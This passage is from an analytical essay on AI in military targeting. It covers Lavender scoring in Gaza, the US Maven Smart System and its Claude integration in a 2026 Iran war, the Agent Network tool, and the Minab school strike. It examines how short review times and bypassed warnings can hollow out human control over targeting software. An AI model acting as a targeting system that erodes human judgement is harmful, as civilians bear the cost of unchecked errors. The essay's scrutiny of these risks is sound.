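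The IDF said in a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. But if software halves civilian deaths per strike while the army carries out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes from the available evidence that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

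### People as scores

Ben Daniel argues that this kind of targeting dehumanises both the people targeted and the officers who target them. Palestinians become scores on a list, and the officers who act on the scores can think of themselves as technicians. His argument concerns both what the targeted person is owed and what happens to an army that works this way.

An attacker does not owe the target a judgement on his personal guilt, since the law of war allows an army to bomb a barracks full of sleeping conscripts without asking what any of them has done. But a conscript's uniform and barracks show that he is a soldier, while a man asleep in his own flat in Gaza has no such marks, so the attacker needs evidence about him in particular.

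It is unclear whether a high score counts as such evidence. If 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed over the fence without paying, there is a 90 per cent chance that a man the police pick at random didn't pay. Most people would still think it wrong to convict him on that basis, because none of the evidence concerns what he did. A person whose phone records resemble a fighter's is in a somewhat similar position.

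A defender of scoring can fairly answer that war doesn't require the certainty of a trial, and that a soldier who sees an armed figure in a window may shoot with far less than 90 per cent certainty. It is also fair to say that phone records are facts about the person, unlike a random pick from a crowd, and that human analysts reason from patterns too. But the soldier may be killed within seconds, while the man at home is usually no immediate danger and the army has time to look at his file. The objection is therefore strongest against the practice that Abraham's sources described, in which the army waited for people to go home and spent 20 seconds deciding whether to kill them.

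The man also can't correct the file, because he doesn't know that it exists or that his second-hand phone once belonged to a militant. The Lieber Institute, at West Point, describes IDF checkpoints in Gaza that reportedly use facial recognition to collect biometric data without people's knowledge or consent. Unlike a criminal suspect, the man has no chance to explain himself, so only an analyst who doubts the file can protect him. If analysts regularly reviewed the intercepted calls, looked for innocent explanations and removed names from the list, much of this objection would no longer apply, even with the same software.

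The claim about the army is harder to settle. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* quotes Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, as saying that reliance on these systems gives the devastation a veneer of rationality. A strike that starts with a score, a file and a form looks carefully considered. An officer who would refuse an order to destroy a whole street might still approve separate strikes on each of its houses.

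Armies killed systematically long before they had machine learning. In the Vietnam War, the American-backed Phoenix programme compiled lists of suspected Viet Cong officials to capture or kill, and set monthly quotas. In Gaza, too, people rather than Lavender chose the threshold, decided to attack suspects at home, kept the checks short and chose the bombs. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army used unguided bombs on junior suspects because it did not want to use expensive ones on what an intelligence officer called "garbage targets".

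GRIP goes further and suggests that the destruction might have been the same without AI, though it concedes that nobody can know. In the cabinet exchange, as reported by Yedioth Ahronoth, Netanyahu responded to the shortage by saying that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude might have bombed Gaza just as heavily without a list. But the chief of staff's answer suggests that the need for approved targets was restraining the army at least a little. Software that supplies thousands of names removes that restraint and gives lawyers and pilots something easier to accept than an order to bomb everything. On this evidence, the policy was the main cause of the deaths, and the software made the policy easier to carry out.

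### Twenty civilians for one fighter

These strikes probably killed more civilians as bystanders than as wrongly identified targets. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the marked person and ten civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians if 90 of the marked people are fighters, and 1,000 if all of them are. In this example, the number of bystanders an army is prepared to kill affects the civilian death toll far more than the accuracy of its software does.

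Abraham's sources said in 2024 that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. In 2026 an interviewee in the film gave figures of 20 and 200. Another, quoted in The National's *Naza review* (2026), says twenty "became a benchmark", and Time Out's review adds that the limit was soon dropped. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

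Ben Kimon quotes the IDF as denying that binding directives ever gave "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. The IDF also denies ever approving a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians, which another interviewee alleged. The first denial would still hold if officers treated 20 civilians as the normal limit and a commander signed for each strike, because no directive would have authorised anything automatically.

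Critics object to such numbers because proportionality requires a judgement about a particular attack. A junior militant might be about to fire a rocket at a town, or he might be a cook. The military advantage of killing him is far greater in the first case, but the permitted number of civilian deaths is the same because it depends on his rank. A fixed limit also distracts from precautions, since an officer who sees 12 expected civilian deaths and a limit of 20 has little reason to look for a less harmful way to attack. Even if 20 deaths would not be excessive, the army must still consider alternatives, such as killing the man on the road the next morning to spare his family.

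The number of civilians killed for each fighter also depends on the list's precision. If every strike kills the marked person and 20 civilians, a perfect list leads to 20 civilian deaths for each fighter killed. At the 84 per cent precision of the earlier example, the number is 24, because a strike on the wrong man kills 21 civilians and no fighter. At 51 per cent it is 40. A commander who accepts 20 civilian deaths for each fighter is therefore accepting more than 20, and can't know how many more without knowing the precision.

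Even the estimate of bystanders may be wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an IDF tool that used mobile phone signals to monitor whether civilians had left an area. Such data give only a rough location, and Gaza had lost most of its electricity, so many people could not charge their phones. If a family's phones were dead, their house could appear empty. The officer would then compare an estimate that was too low with the limit and approve the strike.

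Numerical limits also have legitimate uses, however. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. This rule sent difficult cases to a more senior person, and strikes below the limit still had to be lawful. Limits can also make officers more consistent, and a very low limit protects civilians better than the private judgement of an angry officer. Abraham's sources said that before this war the army had accepted no civilian deaths when it targeted junior militants, and few critics of numerical limits would have wanted to abolish that limit of zero.

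So the objection holds when officers treat the number as permission, but is much weaker when they must stop and ask for approval. In practice, this difference can disappear. American commanders in Iraq asked for approval more than 50 times, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved every strike.

Recommendation software makes the problem worse because it adds targets, and a limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the total. In a war with 50 targets, a limit of 20 allows at most 1,000 civilian deaths. With 37,000 targets, it would allow 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population. No army could justify that many deaths to kill junior militants, but under such a limit no single officer would ever have to approve the total. Ben Daniel makes the same complaint about the law, which examines attacks one at a time. Commanders could address it by also limiting deaths across the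 whole campaign and making someone senior justify each increase in that limit.

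## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States ran much of its campaign, Operation Epic Fury, through the Maven Smart System. Senior officers have spoken proudly of how fast the system let them work. Most of the evidence on Gaza came from anonymous soldiers, whereas many of the figures on Iran are official, though they are counts of different things.

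### From drone video to a map of the battlefield

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, describes five people staring at a screen all day and still missing a lot.

The project's first product was image recognition software that labelled people and vehicles in the video. An early version went to American forces in Somalia and worked badly. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software analysed each frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. Opinions began to shift when it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

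Google, an early partner, left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a dot and get the coordinates for a strike. Palantir built the map, which became the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that "Maven" properly means the whole program, including the image recognition, while the Smart System is the platform that displays the results. Many people call the platform Maven too.

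Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. Image recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target in a video feed, and a user can confirm or reject the label. The user can then ask what could strike the target, and an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other units. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the attack and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

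In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to Maven so users could ask questions in ordinary language. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that Maven can sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. At one point in the war, daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what users did with them.

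Published accounts differ on Claude's role in choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates the other software and makes it easier to use, but doesn't recommend targets. Both accounts could be true. If an officer asks for the most important radar sites and Claude sorts a list that other software produced, Claude has influenced which sites the officer looks at first, even though it didn't find them.

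The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, says the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal. If so, one mistaken record could cause errors in both the target list and the legal check.

### Proposed, processed and struck

"Struck" is the plainest word officials and writers use. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Some writers report this as 13,000 strikes, though a single target can take several bombs.

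The first day was far busier than most. Phillips (2026) reported in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* that Central Command had counted just over 1,700 targets struck after 72 hours, which leaves about 700 for the second and third days together. The average over all 38 days was about 340 a day.

Claims about how many targets the software generated are less certain. Citing the Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But according to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the Post's reporting, Maven with Claude proposed "hundreds" of targets in the lead-up to the attack, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. Kane and Chaudhry may have combined the number of targets struck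 with the report that software proposed some of them. If the other figures are right, at least some of the first day's targets came from elsewhere.

Kane and Chaudhry also write that Maven has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Manson, describes 5,000 as the number of targets the system could "process" in a day with language models, up from around 1,000 before. If American forces had struck 5,000 targets a day, they would have passed the total for the whole campaign on the third day. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an American intelligence chief as saying that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. That rate is even higher, but it includes targets that the system dismisses as well as those it chooses.

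CSIS describes the first day of the war with Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry say that day's tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If they are even roughly right, the tenfold figure can't refer to strikes. It probably refers to how many targets a staff can process, because CSIS also cites an official who says image recognition sped up targeting tenfold and language models sped it up a further fivefold.

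### Minutes per target

Critics fear that at this pace human approval will no longer involve any judgement. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, says that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers had counted six points in their decision cycle that involved people. When she visited in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, but a commander still made the final decision to strike.

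If an army kept 20 reviewers working at all times and assigned one to each target, they would have a combined 28,800 minutes a day. That would allow about 29 minutes to review each target at 1,000 targets a day, and less than 6 minutes at 5,000.

A reviewer with 29 minutes can compare new and old satellite pictures of a building, check its address against the no-strike list and phone an analyst who knows the area. If she has only 6 minutes, she can do little more than read the file the software assembled, so she has to rely on it to judge the building.

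Even these figures are generous. Keeping 20 desks staffed around the clock takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If two people must check each target, the time available per target halves. It halves again if reviewers reject half the proposals, since they must then review 2,000 to approve 1,000.

Some of the checking for many targets in Iran happened before the day of the strike, but the calculation assumes that it all happens that day. Caine said that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, and that the opening salvos hit hundreds of "preplanned" ones. According to Defense One, before anyone schedules an attack, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a lawyer advises the commander. Analysts who studied an airfield for three years may have spent hundreds of hours on it before the war started.

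Manson also points out that the tempo may not be due to AI. Hitting 1,000 targets in a day takes many aircraft and missiles, and the United States had spent a month moving them into the region.

So a high strike rate does not prove hasty review, but it does create a problem with old reviews, because buildings change use. The school at Minab, which an American missile hit on the first day, had once been part of a military base, and the intelligence records were out of date. Fixed targets need to be checked again shortly before an attack, so an army that plans to hit 1,000 at once has to recheck all 1,000 at about the same time.

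At ten minutes per target, the 20 reviewers could finish the check in a little over eight hours. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could have made time for this before the first strike. The speed of the opening attack is therefore a poor excuse for leaving fixed targets unchecked.

Nobody can review the position of a moving or newly discovered target, such as a missile launcher, before finding it. Manson says that some of the targets in Iran were of this kind, but the number isn't public. Their share probably grew as the planned targets ran out. O'Connor cites reporting that by July the head of Central Command had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted.

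At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, the 20 reviewers in the example would have about 85 minutes for each. That could be enough for a serious check if an army really had 20 people doing nothing else. The military has not published how long people spent on each target or how many independent sources they consulted, and both would be needed to determine how much judgement people still exercised.

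### Recognising a vehicle and knowing who is in it

The public figures on Maven's image recognition are old. About a week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In later tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Airwars reports that accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape.

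These numbers seem to predate 2025 and are a poor guide to the accuracy of the software that the Americans used in Iran. CSIS writes that the platform has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no new accuracy figures. The old figures would be hard to use anyway, because readers can't work out the software's precision from an accuracy of 80 per cent alone.

Better recognition would also not prevent another kind of mistake. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells an episode, taken from Manson's book, from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

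If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not show the commander who was inside. The same ability to detect objects had impressed analysts in Somalia, where a hidden person might have been an ambusher, but finding more objects helps only if someone then identifies them.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away.

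The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent the family a letter of condolence. Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, identified the victim as al-Rawi in an investigation with the Independent newspaper, and asked whether AI had played a part. A military spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

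The case does not show that software caused al-Rawi's death. If the car was the intended target, Maven may have identified it correctly, and the fatal mistake may have been missing or disregarding the man beside it. The military's answers are still troubling, because an army that can't say which strikes relied on software can't compare their error rates with those of other strikes or find out whether the software makes civilians safer.

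Manson has also heard the opposite claim, that these systems could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data and allow investigators to trace it. The American agency that runs Maven's image recognition has since introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. If the label stays with a target through to the strike record, families who ask about a strike may get a clearer answer in future.

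### Options within seconds

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a faster tool. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes a network of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are among the suppliers. The department stresses that the network does not select or strike targets by itself, which makes it a decision-support system.

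With Maven, as officials describe it, an officer generally starts by looking at the map or asking a question. Agent Network would watch for developments and bring options to the commander without being asked. According to the announcement, it would cut the time needed both to identify a development and to act on it. Acting faster is hard without shortening human deliberation, although a commander could still spend an hour on an option that took three seconds to produce. An unrequested option also puts pressure on the commander, who will have to explain ignoring it if soldiers are then lost.

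The department promises rigorous testing. However, an intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking how every agent across the department performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). The official, who does not work on Agent Network, thought it would be nearly impossible to govern all the agents. Agent Network is one of seven priority projects the department had promised to demonstrate by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

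### What the military gains from speed

The military replies that speed protects its own people. The best evidence comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that Conley's staff used AI to rewrite top-secret intelligence at a lower classification, so that aircrews could receive it in the cockpit. Warnings that used to take 20 to 30 minutes arrived in two or three seconds. Conley told senators that the Air Force had data indicating the tool had saved many aircraft, but he gave no number.

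The benefit is plausible, since a warning about a missile battery is worth little once the aircraft has flown over it. But the tool warns crews and doesn't recommend targets, so evidence that fast warnings save lives doesn't show that approving targets quickly does too. Targeting errors are also more serious, because they can kill civilians, while a false warning makes a pilot take a longer route.

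Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, defended fast targeting as a way to decide "faster than the enemy can react". This argument is strong for a mobile launcher that will fire at an American base and drive away, but much weaker for a headquarters or a factory, which will still be there after another hour of checking. An army could therefore keep its fastest procedures for targets that move or are about to shoot, and require a slower review for the rest.

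People also disagree about whether hitting more targets sooner helped to win the war. Cooper says his forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. O'Connor reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and Feldstein told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

The military's other reply is that software gives its staff more time to think. Cukor has said that before these tools, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. An analyst working a ten-hour day would have had 18 minutes for analysis. If software took over all the gathering, she could study one target for the full ten hours, or 33 targets for 18 minutes each.

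There is little evidence on whether armies use the time AI saves them to check targets. *Media Monitor* (2026) cites a finding that planning teams using AI agents completed their mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with results at least as good. The item does not name the organisation that ran the test, and it promotes an e-book by Scale AI, which sells military AI. More importantly, the test covered planning in general and did not measure whether people used the saved time to catch wrong targets.

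Stanley hopes that people and machines will catch each other's mistakes. An Air Force lieutenant colonel partly shares this hope in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, where he praises the speed but wants analysts who know when to question a recommendation. Neither offers figures showing that this has reduced errors. Shabibi looked for a reduction in civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in late 2017, and found no evidence of one. Such a comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of changes in the number of strikes or the rules for them, and the software of 2017 was crude.

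Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often follow from unchallenged false assumptions, and software that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. One such feature could be a warning whenever the latest satellite picture of a target is newer than the last human review.

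## The Minab school strike and who answers for it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence that has come out since points mainly to an old record in a targeting database and to commanders who used it despite warnings, although many critics blamed AI straight away.

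### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues at the New York Times used satellite images to trace how the site changed. A fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the grounds gained a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

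American intelligence kept listing the building as military. The Pentagon's main database of possible targets, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years late with a more automated replacement called MARS. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't linked to MIDB. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

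Accounts differ on what the analyst had noticed. The Los Angeles Times mentions changes at the site, but an American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note about new walls should prompt a second look, while one identifying a school should have taken the building off the target list. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the military had instead kept revalidating the building as a target.

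Before the war, analysts had thousands of records to update and ran out of time. According to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, the Turkish outlet Harici's account of a CNN report, analysts began with moving targets that American forces would probably hit first and with sites that threatened American troops. They left fixed sites for later, so the record for the naval base was still more than ten years old when the war began. American forces nevertheless struck the base about an hour after the first bombs fell on Tehran, so commanders did not attack targets in the order analysts had checked them.

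MIDB and MARS both warned users which records needed checking before use, and a target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

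Another available check was "target vetting", an optional procedure that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is not publicly known whether Central Command skipped it, but either answer would be damaging. If the target was vetted, the school passed even though its playground had been visible for nine years.

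### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. Bombing began in Tehran around 9:40 on a school day, and when teachers heard the news, they started phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. He had offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on his way.

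Iranian authorities said the first strikes in the area came at about 10:45, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. At least six hit the naval compound and a seventh hit the school. Barnes and colleagues' newspaper verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base. Only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war. According to some reports, two missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press could not establish how many did.

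Airwars spent months identifying the dead and has named 157 people. Of these, 123 were children, all aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults include 26 school staff and five parents who each also lost at least one child. Airwars estimates that the strike killed 157 to 168 people and injured 95 to 111.

Other counts differ. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by the strongly partisan site Crust News, gives the Minab prosecutor's final figure as 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Iranian officials had earlier said at least 175 people died. CNN attributes to state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. But the Associated Press reports 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars' count is the most trustworthy because it names everyone it counts.

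### The inquiry

Within a week, the military's first two damage assessments indicated that an American strike had hit the school. A third assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence, almost always follows a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered one by early July. A US official told him that a separate investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, had replaced it.

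That general reportedly submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it, and the official said the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that some two dozen Democratic senators wanted a public version. Their letter set a deadline of 20 July (U.S. Senate, 2026). In October, according to Crust News, citing Bloomberg, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections. By early December it had still not appeared.

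The Pentagon has accepted responsibility faster in the past, taking less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. After Minab, President Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June he said, "I don't think it was us." *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, had by then acknowledged that the inquiry linked the strike to an American missile.

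### Human error, haste or missing staff

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor in March, Albergotti (2026) blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. He drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. Even an internet search would have turned up the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

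The claim of human error has good support. Officials told Barnes and colleagues much the same after investigators had looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were at fault. But both articles appeared within three weeks of the strike, and Albergotti's sources were partly describing normal practice. They said each target normally gets a final check in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, but they did not know whether that had happened here. The claim that AI would have caught the error is a guess. American forces already had Maven and the school stayed on the target list, although as far as anyone has reported, nobody used it to check for the error.

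Later accounts give AI a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, relays a September Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the inquiry listed its findings as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Investigators had by then interviewed the service members involved, so this account probably rests on better evidence than the March articles did, although it still retells what unnamed officials said about an unpublished document.

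"Heavy reliance" could also mean several things. Staff may have assumed that any target on Maven's map had already been checked, which would be automation bias. Software may have ranked the base highly. Or Maven may have worked correctly but let commanders attack more targets than people could check. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That broadly fits the Bloomberg account, since correctly processing a ten-year-old record can still lead to a missile strike on a school.

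Other critics point to Pentagon staff cuts. Hegseth slashed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created in late 2022 at the direction of Congress. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. Harici reports that Central Command's team of civilian-casualty specialists shrank from ten to one. The Intercept (2026) adds that Hegseth's Pentagon fired the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the law of war. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had failed to carry out its plan to reduce civilian harm, according to an opinion article on ScheerPost (2026).

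Team size matters when checking targets for signs of civilian use. If each check took 15 minutes, ten people could check 1,000 targets in two and a half ten-hour days. One person would need 25 days and would have nobody to ask when a picture was unclear. Someone had to do these checks, but it isn't known whether the job would have fallen to Central Command's specialists.

Still, the record was already wrong before the cuts, when the civilian-protection office had its full staff. Bryant, who worked in that office and is defending it, says people at the Pentagon knew even then that the no-strike list was out of date. More staff would have improved the odds of finding the school, but the full staff had also missed it.

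These explanations could all be true. Most likely, intelligence staff left a bad record in place for years, the cuts removed some of the people who might have noticed it, and commanders in a hurry then approved the target. AI's role is the least certain part of this account.

### Would it have happened without AI?

Outdated records and planners who trust them are enough to cause this kind of disaster, as a very similar one showed in 1999. The CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it used outdated maps. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

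The naval base at Minab was also an obvious target. It was about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, and the base had probably been on American target lists for years. Planners using spreadsheets could easily have chosen it for the first day.

But speed may have mattered in another way. Iran closed its schools half an hour before the missiles arrived. If American forces had been able to attack only a few hundred targets on the first day, and had left the base for the second, the record would have been just as wrong, but the missile would probably have hit an empty building. It is impossible to know whether a slower army would have waited. Analysts had ranked fixed sites as less urgent to check, which suggests that the strike on the base could have waited.

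The Minab strike is better evidence about the limits of human approval than about the role of AI. Senior officers had to approve the target and the database carried a warning, but neither stopped an error that a recent photograph would have exposed. The strike cannot prove that AI picked the school, or that the children would have lived if AI had not been used. It also doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias, in which people defer to a machine, because here people overruled an automatic warning.

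One strike also does not establish an error rate for the campaign. Cooper told senators in May that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". That is weak evidence that mistakes were rare, because a command with one civilian-harm specialist is unlikely to open many investigations.

### Using AI to check targets

Some targeting experts concluded that the military needs more AI. They told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person for review. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon later moved in this direction with an initiative on AI agents. If that initiative is Agent Network, its stated aim was to give commanders options faster, which creates more to check.

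Checking by software is still a good idea if the army uses it to raise doubts. Suppose a database holds 10,000 fixed sites, 50 of which have become schools, clinics or homes. A program finds 45 of the 50 and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest, about 500 sites. Reviewing these 545 or so files at half an hour each would take a team of 20 about 270 hours in total, or less than two days, which is less work than most safety measures in war require.

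By the same numbers, about eleven in twelve of the program's alarms would be false, and officers who learn this will be tempted to ignore them, as senior commanders reportedly did with the older warnings. The five sites that the program misses would be marked as checked by a computer, so an analyst might trust their records more than old records that had not been checked. An enemy could also list a missile store as a school on a public map, which is a good reason to have an alarm start a review rather than remove a target automatically.

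The most useful safeguard at Minab would have been a warning that nobody could bypass in a hurry. If the database had blocked the strike until a named officer had looked at a recent picture and written down what it showed, the officer would probably have seen a playground. Neither this check nor connecting the 2019 analyst's tool to the target database requires AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But software that raises good questions is of little use without people to answer them, and Shanahan also called targeting a moribund career field, for which he could barely find people in 2017.

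### Precautions and honest mistakes

The law of war does not forbid every mistake. Attackers must take only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that they must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A commander who makes reasonable checks, forms a reasonable belief and still hits a school has not breached the duty to take precautions. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out at the time.

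On the reported facts, that defence looks weak. Signs of a school were visible in commercial satellite images, and the United States had time to examine them before it started the war. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school loses its protection while fighters use it that way, but not merely because it stands beside a naval base. Nothing in the published accounts suggests the Americans targeted the building because it was being used for attacks, and they seem not to have known it was a school.

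That ignorance matters more in deciding whether an individual committed a crime. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake about the facts can rule out both. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the statute. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. After American aircraft attacked the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but held that an unintentional attack was not a war crime.

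In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. The mission considered the building "clearly identifiable" and thought that leaving the database out of date was worse than negligence. The State Department rejected the report as lacking credibility. But the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it would be hard to dismiss the mission as sympathetic to Tehran.

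"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also had little evidence of what American officers knew, because it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The word "indiscriminate" makes more sense on the view that an attacker who never checks what a building is cannot be said to have aimed at a military objective. Otherwise it seems an odd word for a precise missile that hit the building on the target list.

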